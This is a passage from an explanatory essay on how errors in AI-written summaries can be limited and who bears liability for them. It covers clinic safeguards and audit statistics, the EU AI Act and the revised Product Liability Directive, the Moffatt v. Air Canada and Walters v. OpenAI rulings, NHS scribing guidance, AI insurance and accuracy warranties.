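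Copying the critical fields prevents errors in the details that matter most, and the limits on the model's changes reduce errors elsewhere. Abstention covers messages that don't fit the form, such as one where the doctor has added "Come back sooner if your fingers go numb". The 3,000 test messages support the number in the claim, and the audits show whether it is still plausible. The last two safeguards give patients a chance to notice an error and the clinic a chance to repair it, but they don't make errors less frequent.

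The clinic also needs a rule for when to withdraw the claim. Stopping the service after a single error would be too strict, because a service that makes errors at exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of at least one error appearing in any monthly audit. If the clinic stops after two, the chance of an unnecessary stop falls to about 4% a month, and the audit still catches a rise to 1 in 100 about 80% of the time. After any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of message, the clinic should also suspend the claim until new tests are complete.

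The argument's weakest point is probably the text around the copied fields. The model could write "Even if your wrist feels better, follow this advice" above a correctly copied condition, and the automatic comparison would not detect the error. Only the checker and the human reviewers could catch it.

Doubts about assumptions also reduce confidence in the number. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini recommend that engineers express such doubts as probabilities. If the clinic is 90% sure that the test messages are representative, the test's 95% confidence supports an overall confidence of only about 86% (0.90 × 0.95).

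### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of accuracy. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life, and providers must declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15*).

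These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Many intermediaries will probably never fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and assisting in robotic surgery. A chatbot that summarises news or explains a letter resembles none of them. The clinic's service could be covered if it counts as part of a regulated medical device.

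A duty to declare accuracy can reduce errors, because providers have to measure them and buyers can compare the results. How much it helps depends on how accuracy is measured. A provider could report the share of claims that are accurate, which is usually much higher than the share of summaries without errors, and not count omissions.

### Product liability from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out who pays after a product has harmed someone. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

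Several of its rules affect intermediaries directly:

- A warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not settle the matter.
- A supplier can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.
- Foreseeable use includes some foreseeable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. A supplier might therefore struggle to blame a tired nurse who approved a draft without reading it closely.
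- Courts can presume a defect if the supplier withholds evidence, or if proving the defect would be excessively difficult because of the technology's complexity.
- A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. A clinic that sells a rewriting service under its own brand could therefore be liable along with the company that supplied the model.

The directive also has a counterpart to restarting the count, because it treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, even if the modification was a software update. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that this can bring an older product under the new rules. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a model update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also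 creates or increases a hazard.

It is less clear whether a false summary counts as a defect, because the directive covers software but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar point under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company whose model turned "10 days" into "10 weeks" could argue that it, too, had only supplied bad information. The patient could reply that the doctor's information was correct and the software corrupted it. The patient's argument seems stronger when the product's whole purpose is to pass a message on, but courts will have to decide.

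The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A patient whose fracture went untreated could claim, but someone who only lost money because of a wrong summary would have to rely on other national laws. The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

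Member states have been slow to write the new rules into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and on 4 December Ireland had still not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the UK, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software as a product. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report is expected late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

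Product liability mainly moves the cost of an error from the injured person to the company. It may also reduce errors, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. The rules on evidence also give companies a reason to keep logs and test records, which an assurance case also requires.

### Who answers for a false statement

The best-known early ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024. A customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it replied that the customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and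 ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

The link to the correct policy did not protect the airline. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Showing readers the original is a useful safeguard, but a company can't count on it to shift responsibility to them. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company that misreported its own rules, which is an easier case than misreporting someone else's document.

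A US court reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false answer that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its error warnings and other signs in the conversation meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had not believed it, and Walters had not shown that it caused any harm.

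The two cases involved different kinds of claim. Moffatt lost money by relying on a false statement, whereas Walters objected to a statement made to someone else about him. The first situation is more common for an intermediary, because readers use a summary in order to rely on it. Warnings probably carry less weight when the company presents the answer as its own customer service.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, a summary shown with search results. According to Wolf River, the overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. People who see such a summary haven't chosen to question a chatbot, so Google may find it harder than a chatbot provider would to argue that they knew the answer might contain errors.

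Rulings like these decide who pays for errors after they happen. They could lead companies to improve their systems or just to add more warnings. After *Walters*, adding warnings looks like the cheaper way to defend against defamation claims.

### Health guidance, insurance and warranties

In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on "ambient scribing" tools, which record a consultation and draft the notes. To address errors before they reach a patient, it tells health organisations to carry out a clinical safety assessment before using such a tool, and clinicians to review what the tool writes. Under the NHS's safety standards, the assessment includes a clinical safety case, an assurance case about harm to patients. The guidance also warns that a tool that summarises the consultation, instead of only transcribing it, is likely to count as a medical device.

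This is the most likely of the institutional measures here to reduce errors, because it requires staff to look for hazards before launch and keep monitoring afterwards. But it doesn't set a maximum error rate, and clinicians reviewing drafts will miss some mistakes.

Companies can also buy insurance. In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers a business if someone sues it because an AI tool performed badly. The policy doesn't cover every error. It pays only if the tool's performance falls below the level the insurer originally assessed. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began, a drop to 85% could trigger a payment, but the original 5% error rate would not.

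Insurance spreads the cost of errors without removing any. It can still encourage better systems if the insurer tests the model first and charges more to cover an unreliable one, as car insurers do with risky drivers. The insurer then needs the same evidence as the clinic, and it has the same difficulty when a supplier changes the model. In 2025, some insurers instead asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies.

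Warranties on accuracy are rarer. Model suppliers' standard terms usually provide the service "as is" and disclaim any promise that the output will be correct. A supplier that trusted its own figures could agree to pay a fixed sum for each confirmed serious error. At £500 an error, a rate of 1 error in 1,000 messages would cost the supplier 50p a message, but a rate of 1 in 100 would cost £5, so a supplier that exaggerated its reliability would soon lose money. The contract would have to let an independent auditor look for errors, because a supplier that pays only for errors customers report has little reason to help them find more.
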